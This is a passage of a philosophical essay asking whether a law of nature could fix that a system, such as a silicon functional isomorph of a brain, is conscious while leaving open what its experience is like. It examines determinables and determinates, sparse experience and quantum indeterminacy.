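# Whether a law of nature could settle that something is conscious without settling what its experience is like

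## The question and the ideas it needs

A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Thomas Nagel made the phrase famous, and philosophers still use it because nobody has a definition in simpler terms. There is something it is like to bite a lemon or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a rock. To be conscious is to have some experience or other, and every experience also seems to have a specific character, such as the sour taste of the lemon or the throbbing of the toothache. If experience depends on the physical world by laws of nature, could one law guarantee that a system is conscious, but leave what its experience is like to another law, to chance, or to nothing at all?

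The question belongs to philosophy of mind and metaphysics. Its usual test case is a machine organized like a human brain but made of different materials.

### Being conscious, and what it is like

"Conscious" has several everyday senses, but in this report it always means phenomenally conscious, and "presence" means the fact that a system is conscious at all. Lee's *The Light & the Room* separates phenomenal consciousness from wakefulness, responsiveness to one's surroundings and self-awareness. A dreamer may not react to anything in the bedroom or think about herself, yet the dream can still feel some way to her. Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996) also sets aside attention, voluntary control and the ability to report one's own mental states, all of which he thinks are much easier to explain.

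Phenomenal character is what an experience is like for the one who has it. When someone strikes middle C on a piano, we can trace the sound wave through the air to the ear and the resulting signal to the auditory cortex. Chalmers points out that this account leaves two puzzles. One is why any experience accompanies the processing, and the other is why it is this experience, with its particular timbre. As far as we can tell by imagining it, roses might have given us the colour experiences we actually get from blue things. At any moment a person has many experiences together, such as a view of the room, a hum from the street and an ache in one shoulder. Her total experience is everything it is like to be her at that moment, fully specified.

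Writers on consciousness commonly treat presence and character as two things to explain, though they draw the distinction in slightly different ways. In *General and specific consciousness*, Mehta and Mashour (2013) ask what makes a state conscious at all and what gives it its particular character. *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) similarly distinguishes "generic" from "specific" consciousness, and puts the specific question in terms of a perception's content. Both distinctions concern mental states. For example, a neuroscientist may want to know why one visual process in a person's brain is conscious while another in the same brain is not. Presence, however, is a fact about a whole system, and a person can be conscious while much of what goes on in her is not.

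Lee's version of the distinction is the closest to the one needed here. He separates what makes an entity feel some way at all from the way it feels. He says an entity cannot have one without the other, but two entities could be exactly alike in what makes them conscious and still differ in what it is like to be them. He compares this to a lamp in a room. The lamp is on if and only if the room is lit, but two rooms with the same lighting can contain different furniture.

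None of this tells us how many laws there are. Two things to explain might have one explanation.

### Laws connecting the physical to experience

The laws in question are psychophysical laws, which specify which physical conditions bring which experiences. They fit most naturally with naturalistic property dualism, the view that phenomenal properties are not physical but depend on physical ones by laws of nature. Chalmers, its best-known defender, argues that one can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to ours but without experience, and concludes that the physical facts alone do not entail the facts about consciousness. He thinks additional laws connect the two.

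Chalmers's dualism is milder than that of Descartes, who believed in a separate mental substance that acts on the body. Chalmers adds only a further kind of property, and he accepts that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, so his new laws do not interfere with physical laws. He compares the case to electromagnetism, which nineteenth-century physicists failed to explain by mechanical principles and for which Maxwell introduced new fundamental laws. Chalmers thinks a theory of consciousness must similarly add fundamental properties and laws to our account of nature.

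Many philosophers reject the argument and remain physicalists. They can still ask the question about laws, because it has two parts. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) distinguishes the strength of the psychophysical laws from their shape.

Strength concerns the kind of necessity the laws have. They may hold with logical or metaphysical necessity, in which case consciousness is nothing over and above the underlying physical process. Or they may be contingent, like the law of gravity, and could have been otherwise. Physicalists and property dualists disagree mostly about which of these is true.

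Shape concerns how phenomenal properties depend on physical ones, whatever the strength of the connection. Chalmers is chiefly interested in the laws' inputs, meaning the physical properties a system needs to have experience. Candidates include the brain's biochemistry, its quantum-mechanical properties and its causal organization. But shape also covers a law's output. A law might determine the complete experience that goes with each physical condition, or only that there is some experience. Whether a law could settle the presence of experience without settling its character is therefore a question about shape. The question arises whether the laws are necessary or contingent.

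Questions about the form of the laws concern natural possibility, which is what the laws of nature permit. It is logically possible for a plate released in a vacuum above a planet's surface to fly upward, but the laws of nature rule it out. Similarly, our ability to imagine a conscious system with some strange experience, or with none, tells us little about what the laws permit.

The other is that not every law is fundamental. Physicists had the principles of thermodynamics well before they had the statistical mechanics that explains them, and Chalmers expects the science of consciousness to develop the same way, finding high-level regularities first and a small set of basic laws much later, if ever. A true and lawful generalization about brains and experience may therefore just follow from more basic laws.

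### Same organization, different material

A functional organization is a pattern of causal relations, considered apart from whatever stands in those relations. Chalmers defines it by specifying a number of components, a number of possible states for each component, and a system of dependencies. The dependencies specify how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on inputs from outside, and how the system's outputs depend on those earlier states. The definition otherwise leaves open the nature of the components and their states.

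A staircase light with a switch on each floor is a small example. It has three components, two switches and a lamp, each with two states. Pressing a switch changes its state, and the lamp is on when the switches are in opposite positions. The same organization could be built with copper wire, with water pipes and valves, or with three clerks passing notes. A physical system realizes the organization if one can divide it into the right number of parts, with the right number of states, so that the causal dependencies among the parts match the specification. Three objects that merely happened to go through the same sequence of states would not qualify, because the match has to be causal.

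The substrate is the physical material and mechanisms that carry out the organization, such as copper, water or, in our case, neurons and their chemistry. Many functionalists think that only the organization matters for the mind. Godfrey-Smith (2023) calls this position "substrate-neutral" and describes it as holding that the hardware makes only a practical difference, and that a computer without proteins or DNA could have the organization of a human mind.

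Any complicated system has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. At a very coarse grain, the brain is probably a two-component system, with one component per hemisphere, and a simple device could share that organization without doing anything a person does. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine all the system's behavioural capacities. His working example is the level of single neurons, though he allows that a coarser level might be enough or a finer one might be necessary.

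Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this fine-grained organization and are currently in corresponding states. Without the second condition, the sleeping twin of a person who is awake might count as her isomorph, though the twin does not share her experiences.

Isomorphism requires much more than similar behaviour. Ned Block described a giant look-up table, a machine that stores an output for every possible pattern of inputs. It could give every answer a person would give in conversation, but nothing inside it would correspond to the interactions among her neurons, so it would not be her isomorph.

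Nobody knows whether an isomorph of a human being could be built out of silicon, and perhaps some feature of neurons cannot be copied. Chalmers observes that this would not affect his thesis, because it is conditional: if a system is an isomorph of a conscious being, then it has the same experiences. The question about presence and character can also be read conditionally, as asking what the laws would imply for such a machine if there were one.

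### The tomato, and four answers

Suppose a person and her silicon functional isomorph are each looking at a ripe tomato. When asked its colour, both say "red". The isomorph can pick the tomato out from a bowl of oranges as quickly as she can, and it can tell apart all the shades that she can. Here, "red experience" means the kind of experience she has when she looks at red things. The isomorph's use of the word "red" does not by itself show that it is having a red experience, because it would use the same word even if tomatoes looked to it the way the sky looks to her.

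Some would deny that the silicon isomorph has any experience. In *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad formulates a "biological requirement", the thesis that biological states are necessary for consciousness, at least given the laws of nature. If that is true, and nothing in the silicon system counts as a biological state, the isomorph says "red" but has no experience. Philosophers call this a case of absent qualia. When isomorphs have experiences that differ in character, they call it a case of inverted qualia. Suppose for now that the isomorph is conscious. What is left to settle about its experience, and what settles it?

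A determinable is a property that a thing can have in more specific ways, which are called its determinates (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Determinables and Determinates*). Colour is a determinable, and red is one of its determinates. Red is also a determinable, and scarlet is one of its determinates. Papineau treats consciousness as a determinable, with being in pain and tasting chocolate among its determinates. Whether he is right will need careful examination.

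"The law settles that the isomorph is conscious, but not what its experience is like" could mean several things. There are four distinct answers, the last of which denies that the two matters can be settled separately.

(a) The isomorph is conscious, but its experience has no determinate character. There is something it is like for it to look at the tomato, but no further fact about whether this is like seeing red, seeing blue or anything else in particular. This claim is stronger than saying the experience is faint or murky, since a washed-out pink is as determinate as a bright red. It is also stronger than saying we could never find out what the experience is like.

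(b) The isomorph's experience has a determinate character, but no law fixes that character. Suppose the isomorph has a blue experience. The physical facts and the laws together would also have allowed a green one, and a second silicon isomorph, identical atom for atom, might be having it. The laws might still give odds for blue and green, which would amount to a probabilistic law about character, or, in a stronger version of the view, they might give no odds at all.

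(c) On the two-law view, one law fixes whether something is conscious and a separate law fixes what its experience is like. The first, a presence law, fixes only that anything with a certain functional organization is conscious. Under the second, a character law, what the experience is like depends at least partly on the substrate. For example, neurons with this organization produce a red experience, while silicon with the same organization produces a blue one.

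(d) On the one-law view, a single law fixes a system's total experience, and whether it has any experience follows from that. There is no separate step at which the isomorph becomes conscious, just as a law that gives a planet's velocity needs no second law to determine whether the planet is moving.

Under answer (a), there is no fact about character for a law to determine. Under (b), there is such a fact, but the laws do not determine it. On the two-law view, the laws together determine everything about the isomorph's experience, and only the presence law, taken alone, leaves something open.

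The one-law view has two versions, which differ in whether the substrate is one of the law's inputs. Chalmers holds that it is not. Under his principle of organizational invariance, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences, so if the person has a red experience, the silicon isomorph does too. But a single law could just as well take both organization and substrate as inputs and give a red experience for neurons and a blue one for silicon. If *F* is functional organization, *S* is substrate and *E* is total experience, Chalmers's version of the law is *E* = *L*(*F*) and the other is *E* = *L*(*F*, *S*).

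That second version is easy to confuse with the two-law view. In discussing inverted qualia, Chalmers describes a position on which the presence of experience depends only on functional organization, while its nature depends on physiological make-up or some other non-functional factor. A single law could produce this pattern. Suppose that *L*(*F*, *S*) yields some experience for the human *F* whatever the value of *S*, and that only the kind of experience varies with *S*. Then it is no accident that everything with the human organization is conscious, but this regularity follows from *L*, much as the thermodynamic principles follow from statistical mechanics, without an independent presence law. A defender of the two-law view therefore has to claim, beyond the pattern Chalmers describes, that the presence law holds in its own right and does not merely follow from a law that already fixes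 the whole experience.

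## Is being conscious a determinable?

Whether a law could settle that something is conscious without settling what its experience is like depends partly on how being conscious relates to the specific ways of being conscious. Perhaps an experience consists of consciousness plus some further ingredient, in which case each could have its own law. Or perhaps there is no further ingredient, and being conscious relates to tasting chocolate as being coloured relates to being scarlet. Papineau accepts this comparison with colour and calls consciousness a determinable. To check the comparison, we need to know what features determinables have and whether being conscious shares them.

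### How red is related to colour

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson introduced the terms "determinable" and "determinate" in *Logic, Part I* (1921). He began with two sentences that look alike, "Plato is a man" and "Red is a colour". We class many individuals as men because they share certain characteristics, but Johnson denied that red, yellow and green share any such characteristic. He thought we group them as colours because of the special way in which they differ. A surface cannot be both red and blue all over, though it can be both red and circular.

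Johnson also distinguished two ways of making a description more specific. One is determination, which makes an adjective already in the description more precise, as in going from "red" to "scarlet". The other is adding an unrelated adjective, as in going from "red" to "red and round".

Yellow is a determinate of colour, but in 1959 John Searle denied that it is also a determinate of "yellow or angry", even though anything yellow is yellow or angry and "yellow" is the more specific description. In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed that *P* is a determinate of *Q* when being *P* is being *Q* in a specific way. Anything *P* must then be *Q*, but something could be *Q* without being *P*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which traces this history, Yablo acknowledged that this one-way entailment is not enough for determination. "Red and round", for example, is not a determinate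 of "red", although it entails "red" and "red" does not entail it.

The same entry lists fourteen features that philosophers commonly ascribe to determinables and determinates. Five of them matter here. If *P* is a determinate of *Q*, then:

- Increased specificity: to be *P* is to be *Q* in a specific way.
- Non-conjunctive specification: *P* is not the conjunction of *Q* with some property independent of *Q*. Being red is not being coloured plus something else.
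- Determinate incompatibility: nothing has *P* and, at the same time, another determinate of *Q* at the same level of specificity. A surface cannot be both red and blue all over.
- Comparability: *P* resembles the other determinates of *Q* at its level, and we can compare them in respect of *Q*. Red is closer to orange than to blue.
- Requisite determination: whatever has *Q* has some determinate of *Q* at every level of specificity. A coloured thing must be red or blue or some other colour, and a red thing must be scarlet or crimson or some other shade.

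If requisite determination holds for consciousness, a law that guarantees that something is conscious also guarantees that its experience has some specific character, although it does not settle which. Some philosophers think the principle has exceptions, and the next section considers whether experience is one.

### Colour as a space

Eric Funkhouser's 2006 model represents these features geometrically. Each axis of a space is a dimension along which the determinates of a property can differ in respect of that property. For colour, the axes are hue, saturation and brightness, so each point is a triple (*h*, *s*, *b*). The whole space corresponds to colour, the reds occupy a region of it, the scarlets occupy a smaller region inside the reds, and a perfectly specific shade is a single point.

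On this model, *B* is a determinate of *A* if and only if *A* and *B* have the same dimensions, *B* keeps whatever is fixed in *A*, and the region for *B* is a proper part of the region for *A*. Triangles, for example, can differ in their angles but not in having three sides, so the second condition requires every determinate of being triangular to include having three sides.

The requirement about dimensions rules out some properties that are more specific than a determinable but are not determinates of it. Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, gives the example of being red in Japan, which is more specific than being red, but location is not one of the ways in which colours differ as colours.

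On this model, colours exclude one another because a uniform patch can occupy only one point. This guarantees exclusion only between points, since regions can overlap. Burgundy, for example, belongs to both the reds and the dark colours.

Johnson noticed that colour varies in hue, brightness and saturation, but he counted it as a single determinable because none of the three can appear without the others. This will matter when we come to sight and hearing.

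### Seeing red while hearing a bell

Being conscious fits the specificity criterion well. Anyone with a toothache is conscious, a person can be conscious without one, and having a toothache seems to be a way of being conscious. Perkins builds on this by defining phenomenal characters as "superdeterminates" of consciousness, meaning determinates that have no further determinates.

The incompatibility requirement is harder to meet. If seeing red and hearing a bell are both determinates of being conscious, they should exclude each other as red and blue do, but a person can see a red tomato and hear a bell at the same moment. Leaving conjunctions aside, Searle required that for any two terms that specify a determinable, one must either entail the other or entail its negation. Seeing red and hearing a bell don't meet this criterion, because seeing red neither entails nor rules out hearing a bell.

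Perkins illustrates the difficulty with three perceivers and a radio. One can only see, one can only hear, and one, whom he calls Complex, can do both. Intuitively, Complex has the first perceiver's visual character and the second's auditory character. But if these are both superdeterminates of consciousness, and superdeterminates exclude one another, nobody could have both.

Perkins considers three solutions. The first is that one part of Complex's brain has the visual character and another part has the auditory one, as different parts of a flag have different colours. Perkins objects that it is Complex who is conscious, and parts of his brain are conscious at most derivatively. The second is that Complex has only a combined character, and neither of the simpler ones. Perkins finds this mysterious, because we would ordinarily expect someone with a combined character to have the characters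 it combines. He instead gives up incompatibility as a general principle. A parent can have both a son and a daughter, and a pet-owner can own both a dog and a cat, although these are different ways of being a parent or a pet-owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has examples closer to perception, such as a sauce that is both sour and sweet.

I would not give up the principle so quickly; a less costly repair is available.

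A red experience is only part of what it is like to be someone, and the trouble comes from treating it as a complete way of being conscious. Suppose instead that the most specific determinates of being conscious are total experiences. Seeing the tomato while hearing the bell is part of one total experience, and seeing the same tomato in silence is part of another. Nobody can have both total experiences at once, because each settles everything about what it is like to be her at that moment. Total experiences also satisfy Searle's criterion, since each either includes hearing a bell or excludes it.

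This does not require the view that Perkins found mysterious. Complex really has the visual character, but that character is only part of what it is like to be Complex. In Funkhouser's terms, the visual character is a region containing some total experiences with the radio's noise and others without it. This region can overlap with the region for hearing the noise, just as the reds overlap with the dark colours.

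This repair does not prove much, however, because it also works for pets. Owning only a dog excludes owning a dog and a cat, and a complete list of someone's pets excludes every other complete list. Total experiences would exclude one another in the same way even if consciousness were a loose collection of unrelated things.

Going from "seeing red" to "seeing red and hearing a bell" looks like going from "red" to "red and round", in which case hearing the bell adds to the red experience without making it more specific. Total experiences could still be determinates of *being conscious*, provided that a total experience is not the conjunction of being conscious with something independent of being conscious. Seeing red and hearing a bell each already involve being conscious, so a total experience could be a conjunction of experiences without having consciousness as a separate conjunct.

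### Comparing a red with a sound

Johnson thought that we cannot compare colour and pitch because they fall under no higher determinable. He was writing about the qualities, but the same seems true of our experiences of them. It is hard to say, for example, whether seeing scarlet is more like hearing middle C or smelling pine. Colour experiences differ in hue and sound experiences differ in pitch, and no obvious dimension includes both.

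We should not treat Johnson's claim as decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* points out that he also said each determinate falls under only one determinable, which conflicts with his account of degrees of determination. Scarlet, for example, falls under both red and colour. If one determinable can fall under another, we cannot just assume that colour experience falls under none.

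Total experiences help here too, but only in some cases. We can write a total experience as a list (*v*, *a*, …), where *v* is its visual part, *a* is its auditory part, and so on. We can then count one total experience as closer than another to a given experience if it is closer in at least one part and no further away in any. By this definition, seeing a scarlet tomato while hearing a bell is closer to seeing a crimson tomato while hearing the bell than to seeing a blue one while hearing a drum. But we can't use the definition to decide whether silencing the bell or turning the tomato blue would make the larger difference to what the experience is like. For that, we would need a way to weigh differences in sight against differences in sound, and it is hard to see where we would get one.

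On some accounts, consciousness would not be a determinable if there were gaps in the similarity relations between experiences. In 2001 David Denby modelled determinables as metric spaces, which have a distance between every two points. But established determinables have such gaps too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the questions of whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or a hexagon, and whether the smell of pine is closer to that of roses or violets. Neither has a clear answer, yet few people conclude that shape is not a determinable.

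The more serious problem is that two total experiences might have no part in common, as with a perceiver who can only see and one who can only hear. We could add a "not applicable" value to each dimension. Johnson did something similar in botany, where the form of the corolla classifies plants but does not apply to those without a corolla. However, a being with "not applicable" on every dimension would have no experience at all, so we must leave that point out of the space. Being conscious then amounts to having a value other than "not applicable" on at least one dimension.

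A colour cannot have hue without brightness, which is why Johnson counted colour as one determinable. Sight and hearing can occur separately, so by his standard consciousness looks more like a family of determinables than a single one. Someone could reply that seeing and hearing together has a character of its own, beyond what each has alone. Even if that is right, it does not show that either needs the other. The separability of sight and hearing seems to be the best reason for doubting that being conscious is a determinable in exactly the sense that colour is.

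### Would degrees of consciousness supply a common dimension?

If some experiences are more conscious than others, all experiences have at least one thing in common, which is that each is conscious to some degree. Some philosophers think the idea of degrees of consciousness is conceptually confused. Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that their main objections fail. He thinks whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most theories imply it does.

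In a related dispute about the word "conscious", Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* that it sometimes works as a minimal-standard gradable adjective, like "wet". One towel can be wetter than another, but any water at all makes a towel wet. On this usage, a barely conscious creature is still conscious, and degrees of consciousness are compatible with a sharp difference between some consciousness and none. This claim about meaning does not by itself show that consciousness has degrees.

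If consciousness comes in degrees, we could compare the experience of seeing red with that of hearing a bell by their degree. But degree could not be the only dimension, because the two experiences might have the same degree and still feel completely different. In this respect consciousness is unlike mass, a determinable whose determinates differ only in amount. We would still need hue for colour experiences and pitch for sounds, and we would still have the problem of how to combine them.

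If consciousness comes in degrees, and being conscious is having a degree above zero, then a presence law, which settles only that a system is conscious, leaves open the degree as well as the character of its experience. A law that fixed the degree would settle more than that the system is conscious, even if it left open whether the experience is of red or blue.

### Three rival models

On a conjunctive model, having a red experience is being conscious and also having some further property *K*. The old definition of a human being as a rational animal has this form. *K* has to be a real component of having a red experience, because it is easy to construct a property that merely makes the definition true. Let *K* be the property of *either not being conscious or having a red experience*. Anything that is conscious and has this *K* has a red experience, but rocks also have this *K* because they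 are not conscious. We could analyse scarlet in the same way and learn nothing about colour.

A real *K* might be a red quality that can exist without anyone experiencing it, and that becomes part of an experience when consciousness is added. The theories of Uriah Kriegel and Sam Coleman, which come up later, have something of this shape. With two such ingredients there is an obvious job for each of two laws:

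*F* → *C* and *S* → *K*

The isomorph's functional organization *F* makes it conscious (*C*), and its silicon substrate *S* gives its experience a blue quality where neurons would give it a red one.

The problem is that if *C* and *K* are independent, each should be able to occur without the other. If *C* can occur without any *K*, a system could be conscious in no specific way, contrary to requisite determination. If *K* can occur without *C*, a lump of silicon might have a blue quality that nobody experiences. A defender can say that *C* never occurs without some *K*, but must then explain the connection. Leibniz noticed that conjunctions also have no direction. We can take "animal" as the general term and "rational" as the specification, or the reverse. Likewise, the conjunction of *C* and *K* gives one system two properties, but nothing in it makes *K* a way of being conscious.

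It is also hard to say what the second ingredient would be. If we try to subtract colour from scarlet, we find no colourless remainder that made it scarlet. Johnson denied that the shades share a property of being coloured at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates*, his denial assumes that a shared determinable would be like a shared part, which one could remove to leave an independent property. Subtracting consciousness from a toothache seems no easier. The damaged tooth and the nerve signals remain, but they caused the pain and were not an ingredient of how it felt. Anyone who believes in unexperienced qualities will disagree, and needs an argument for them.

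A disjunctive model identifies being conscious with having one of the total experiences:

*C* = *T*₁ or *T*₂ or *T*₃ or …

Requisite determination is then trivial, because the only way to satisfy the list is to satisfy something on it. A law that gives the isomorph *T*₇ thereby makes it conscious, so a presence law would be redundant. By itself, a presence law would imply that the isomorph has *T*₁ or *T*₂ or one of the others. That could be true, but it looks more like a consequence of whatever determines the particular *T* than like a basic law.

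It is hard to say what qualifies a state for the list. "Yellow or angry" is also a disjunction, so defenders of disjunctive accounts usually require the items to resemble one another. For consciousness, this requirement brings back the problem of colours and sounds. Gideon Rosen raises a different objection, that a person can understand "blue" without having any conception of cerulean. We likewise seem to understand "conscious" without any idea of what most of the states on the list are like, including a bat's experiences.

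The second-order model does without the list. A system is conscious if it has some property or other that is a phenomenal character. With Φ for "is a phenomenal character", *x* is conscious if and only if

∃*P* (Φ(*P*) and *x* has *P*).

Hugh Mellor treated determinables in general as properties of their determinates. Arthur Prior found a similar idea in Locke, for whom calling a thing coloured means that one of its qualities belongs to the class of colours. This model fits cases where a system's organization guarantees that it has experience and its substrate determines what kind. Under a presence law, *F* would bring some property *P* that has Φ, and a character law would determine which *P*. But a law that directly gave the isomorph a blue experience would again make it conscious without help from a presence law, because Φ is a property of the blue experience and not of the isomorph.

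We still have no explanation of what Φ consists in. Johnson would have denied that there is any such thing, just as he denied that red and blue share a further property that makes them colours. We also cannot combine this model with Perkins's definition, because he defines phenomenal characters as the most specific ways of being conscious, and it would then be circular to define being conscious as having one of them.

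If being conscious is a determinable, there is neither a separate *K* nor a list to explain. A tomato has no plain colour apart from its specific shade, and the isomorph likewise has no bare consciousness, apart from its total experience, for a presence law to produce. The two laws therefore could not supply two separate ingredients, but they could still narrow the possibilities. The presence law would place the isomorph somewhere in the space of total experiences, and the character law would determine where. Whether the presence law could then be basic depends partly on whether things have their determinables because they have their determinates, as a tomato might be red because it is scarlet.

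## Can an experience lack a determinate character?

If answer (a) is right, the silicon isomorph is conscious but its experience has no determinate character, so requisite determination has an exception. Perhaps the principle holds for tomatoes and triangles but not for experience. Several familiar experiences do seem to lack details that every physical object must have.

### Speckles and words

Most people can easily imagine a speckled hen, but few can say how many speckles their imagined hen has. A real hen has a definite number of speckles, while the imagined one seems to have many but no particular number. Similarly, when you look at one word on a printed page, the words near the margin look like text but not like any particular words.

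Maybe the details are there and we just fail to report them. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people an array of letters, such as three rows of four. They said they had seen all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only three or four. Sperling then used a tone, sounded just after the array vanished, to tell them which row to report. They could name three or four letters from whichever row he chose, so information about nearly all the letters must have outlasted the array. On one interpretation, people had a conscious image of all the letters and lost most of it before they could report it. On another, their brains registered the shapes unconsciously, and they experienced only rows of letters until the tone drew their attention to one row. The result fits both interpretations, so we can't assume that an experience lacks the details a person can't report.

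The philosopher Rick Grush thinks that some experience is generic. Yetter-Chappell, in *Low-Res Consciousness*, quotes his view that a word at the edge of vision is present to the reader "just as the generic text word". A generic word can seem perfectly clear, so Grush does not mean that the word looks blurred. If someone swaps the words in the margin while the reader's eyes are moving, she may notice nothing, because what she sees still looks like text.

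### What a blurred chart leaves open

Even if Grush is right that the reader's experience leaves open which word is in the margin, what the experience is like may still be fully determinate.

Michael Tye's example of blur shows the difference. At the optometrist, you see the fifth row of letters through a blur. You can't tell exactly where the strokes are, so you can't identify the letters. Tye concludes that your visual experience is indeterminate. Yetter-Chappell objects that the blurred look is complete in every detail. A printer could reproduce it, and every printed dot would have an exact shade. Only the arrangement of the strokes on the real chart is left open.

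The content of an experience is the way it presents the world. On Yetter-Chappell's account, a blurry experience has indeterminate content but a determinate character. The hen may be a similar case. If a painter suggests speckles with a few dry brushstrokes, nobody can say how many speckles the painted hen has, although each stroke has an exact shape and place on the canvas.

Our words can also make a determinate experience look indeterminate. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, mentions turquoise, which is kind of blue and kind of green but not straightforwardly either. Someone looking at a turquoise wall may experience one exact shade, even if there is no right answer about whether that experience is of blue. Likewise, the isomorph's experience might fall between our colour words. Answer (a) would still be false, because there would be a complete fact about what the experience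 was like.

### Sparse experience

Yetter-Chappell thinks there are better examples than blur. She fixes her eyes on a point straight ahead and attends to a lavender water bottle at the edge of her view. The bottle looks coloured, and it looks light and not red, but it doesn't look any specific colour. In very dim light, by contrast, the bottle looks a definite grey, and she merely knows that it has some other colour. She calls the peripheral experience "sparse", meaning that the shade is missing from how the experience feels as well as from the information it gives her about the bottle.

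Yetter-Chappell draws on both introspection and physiology. The cones, the cells in the retina that respond to colour, are far less dense at the edge than at the centre. The visual cortex also gives much less space to each degree of peripheral vision, and it pools and averages the signals. So the brain has little information about peripheral colours, and peripheral colour experience seems to contain little detail. She argues that the best explanation is that it does contain little detail.

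Physiology alone would not be enough to settle what an experience is like. With one eye closed, we receive no light from the region of the blind spot, yet we see no hole there. Suppose we met one-eyed aliens with a similar gap in the retina who reported a hole in their visual experience there. We could suppose that their brains fill in the hole without their noticing, but it would be simpler to believe them. Yetter-Chappell thinks we should likewise believe our own reports about peripheral colour.

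This inference seems reasonable, though it is weaker for us than for the aliens. A hole would be easy to notice, but someone who can't say what shade the bottle looks may have poor access to a shade that is there, as Sperling's subjects may have had poor access to the letters. Yetter-Chappell's examples from hearing don't rely on a shade we might have overlooked. When a baby cries somewhere to your right, the cry seems to come from the right, but not from any exact place. A barn owl, which can locate a sound to within two or three degrees, might find such an experience unintelligible. If two sounds are between about 2 and 20 milliseconds apart, listeners can tell that they are not simultaneous but not which came first. She suggests, more tentatively, that the listeners' experience itself leaves out the order.

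Yetter-Chappell explicitly denies that sparse experiences are unsettled, so on her view these claims don't support answer (a). She describes the missing shade as a "determinate absence". Her experience of the bottle is fully settled even though it has no specific shade in it, just as the smell of bread is fully settled even though it doesn't include the distance to the oven.

Let *V*(*q*) be a visual experience of one exact shade, *q*, and let *V*(*R*) be a sparse experience that is specific only down to a region *R* of the colour space. *V*(*R*) excludes *V*(*q*), as blue excludes red, because an experience can't both include an exact shade for the bottle and leave it out. *V*(*R*) is therefore an alternative to *V*(*q*), rather than an unfinished *V*(*q*) that lacks a determinate it ought to have. So the space of colour experiences has more points than the space of colours, because some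 experiences correspond to whole regions of colours.

If *R* contains all the reds, *V*(*R*) may be an experience that has phenomenal redness but no determinate of it, which would make it a counterexample to requisite determination. Even so, the total experience that includes *V*(*R*) is a completely specific way of being conscious, and according to answer (a), the isomorph has no such total experience.

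### Lines that look equally long

*The visual presence of determinable properties* (Stazicker 2018) defends a similar view with a different argument. In a series of lines, no line looks different in length from its neighbours, but the first and last clearly look different in length. If visual experience presents a length for each line, then it must present different lengths for some neighbouring lines, even though they look equally long. It is hard to see how a viewer's experience could do this without disposing her to judge that the lines differ.

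Stazicker answers that visual experience presents ranges of length rather than exact lengths. Suppose you see one line as between 9.995 and 10.005 cm long, and a second as between 10.002 and 10.012 cm. The ranges overlap, so the lines might be equal, and you can't tell them apart by sight. If you see a third line as between 10.015 and 10.025 cm, its range doesn't overlap with the first line's, so you can tell those two apart. We use centimetres to describe the ranges, but the viewer need not think in them. Stazicker also argues from the limits of eyesight. If your visual system responds in the same way to all lengths within about a hundredth of a centimetre, nothing about how your experience works gives us a reason to think it presents one exact length.

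If this is right, the ranges we experience sometimes differ in ways we cannot notice, so introspection does not tell us exactly what our experiences present. That weakens the evidence for sparse colour, which relies partly on how the bottle seems. It also weakens a common objection to answer (a), that anyone can tell from her own case that experience is always completely determinate.

Like Yetter-Chappell, Stazicker denies that these experiences are unsettled. On his view, you experience a range rather than an exact length, so it is not vague which exact length you experience. He also mentions, but does not develop, a model on which a maximally determinate experience can present a merely determinable property. *V*(*R*) fits that model.

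He does allow that the range to which a visual response is sensitive depends on what counts as normal viewing conditions, and that "normal" is vague. There may be no fact about whether the range ends at 10.005 cm or very slightly beyond it. Stazicker points out that something else may select a definite range. But if nothing does, there is no fact about which of two nearly identical experiences you are having. This would be real indeterminacy of character, and it is the visual case closest to answer (a). However, the candidate experiences would differ by less than anyone could notice, whereas the candidates for the isomorph's experience would include red and blue.

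### Spin without a value

On one family of accounts, the world is indeterminate when there are several fully determinate states of affairs and no fact about which of them obtains. Jessica Wilson proposes instead that an object can have a determinable without having a unique determinate of it. In "gappy" cases it has none of the determinates at a given level, and in "glutty" cases it has more than one. Her example of a glut is an iridescent feather that is red from one angle and blue from another. If neither angle is privileged, the feather is coloured but has no single colour.

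Quantum mechanics supplies an example of a gap. If we measure an electron's spin along any direction, we find one of two values, up or down. Take two directions at right angles, *x* and *z*, and an electron that is in the state "up along *x*". In the mathematics of the theory, this state is an equal combination of the two *z* states:

*x*-up = (*z*-up + *z*-down)/√2

The probability of a result is the square of the number in front of it, so a measurement along *z* has probability (1/√2)² = ½ of giving "up" and the same probability of giving "down". On the orthodox interpretation, the electron had no value for spin along *z* before the measurement. In Wilson's terms, it had the determinable *spin along z* but neither of its determinates.

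Calosi and Wilson (2019) argue that the determinable-based approach can handle all the sources of quantum indeterminacy, while the rival approach, on which it is unsettled which determinate state obtains, cannot. Other philosophers doubt that quantum mechanics involves this sort of indeterminacy. Still, if Wilson's account is at least coherent, we can't dismiss answer (a) as contradictory. The isomorph would have the determinable *being conscious* and either no total experience or more than one.

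A glut, in which the isomorph has two total experiences at once, is hard to make sense of. The feather is red relative to one angle and blue relative to another, but it is unclear what the two experiences would be relative to. They could not be relative to two parts of the machine, because then there would be two conscious subjects, each with its own determinate experience. Total experiences also exclude one another, as we saw.

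A gap is easier to state, but the comparison with spin gives it little support. An electron with no value along *z* has a definite value along *x*, which is why it has none along *z*. Its quantum state also gives exact probabilities for a measurement in any direction. Physicists who accept the gap do so because of something definite they know about the electron. The isomorph has a definite physical state, but nobody has proposed a definite fact about its experience that would explain why the experience lacks a character, as spin along *x* explains the lack of a value along *z*.

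### Specific in some respects, or in none

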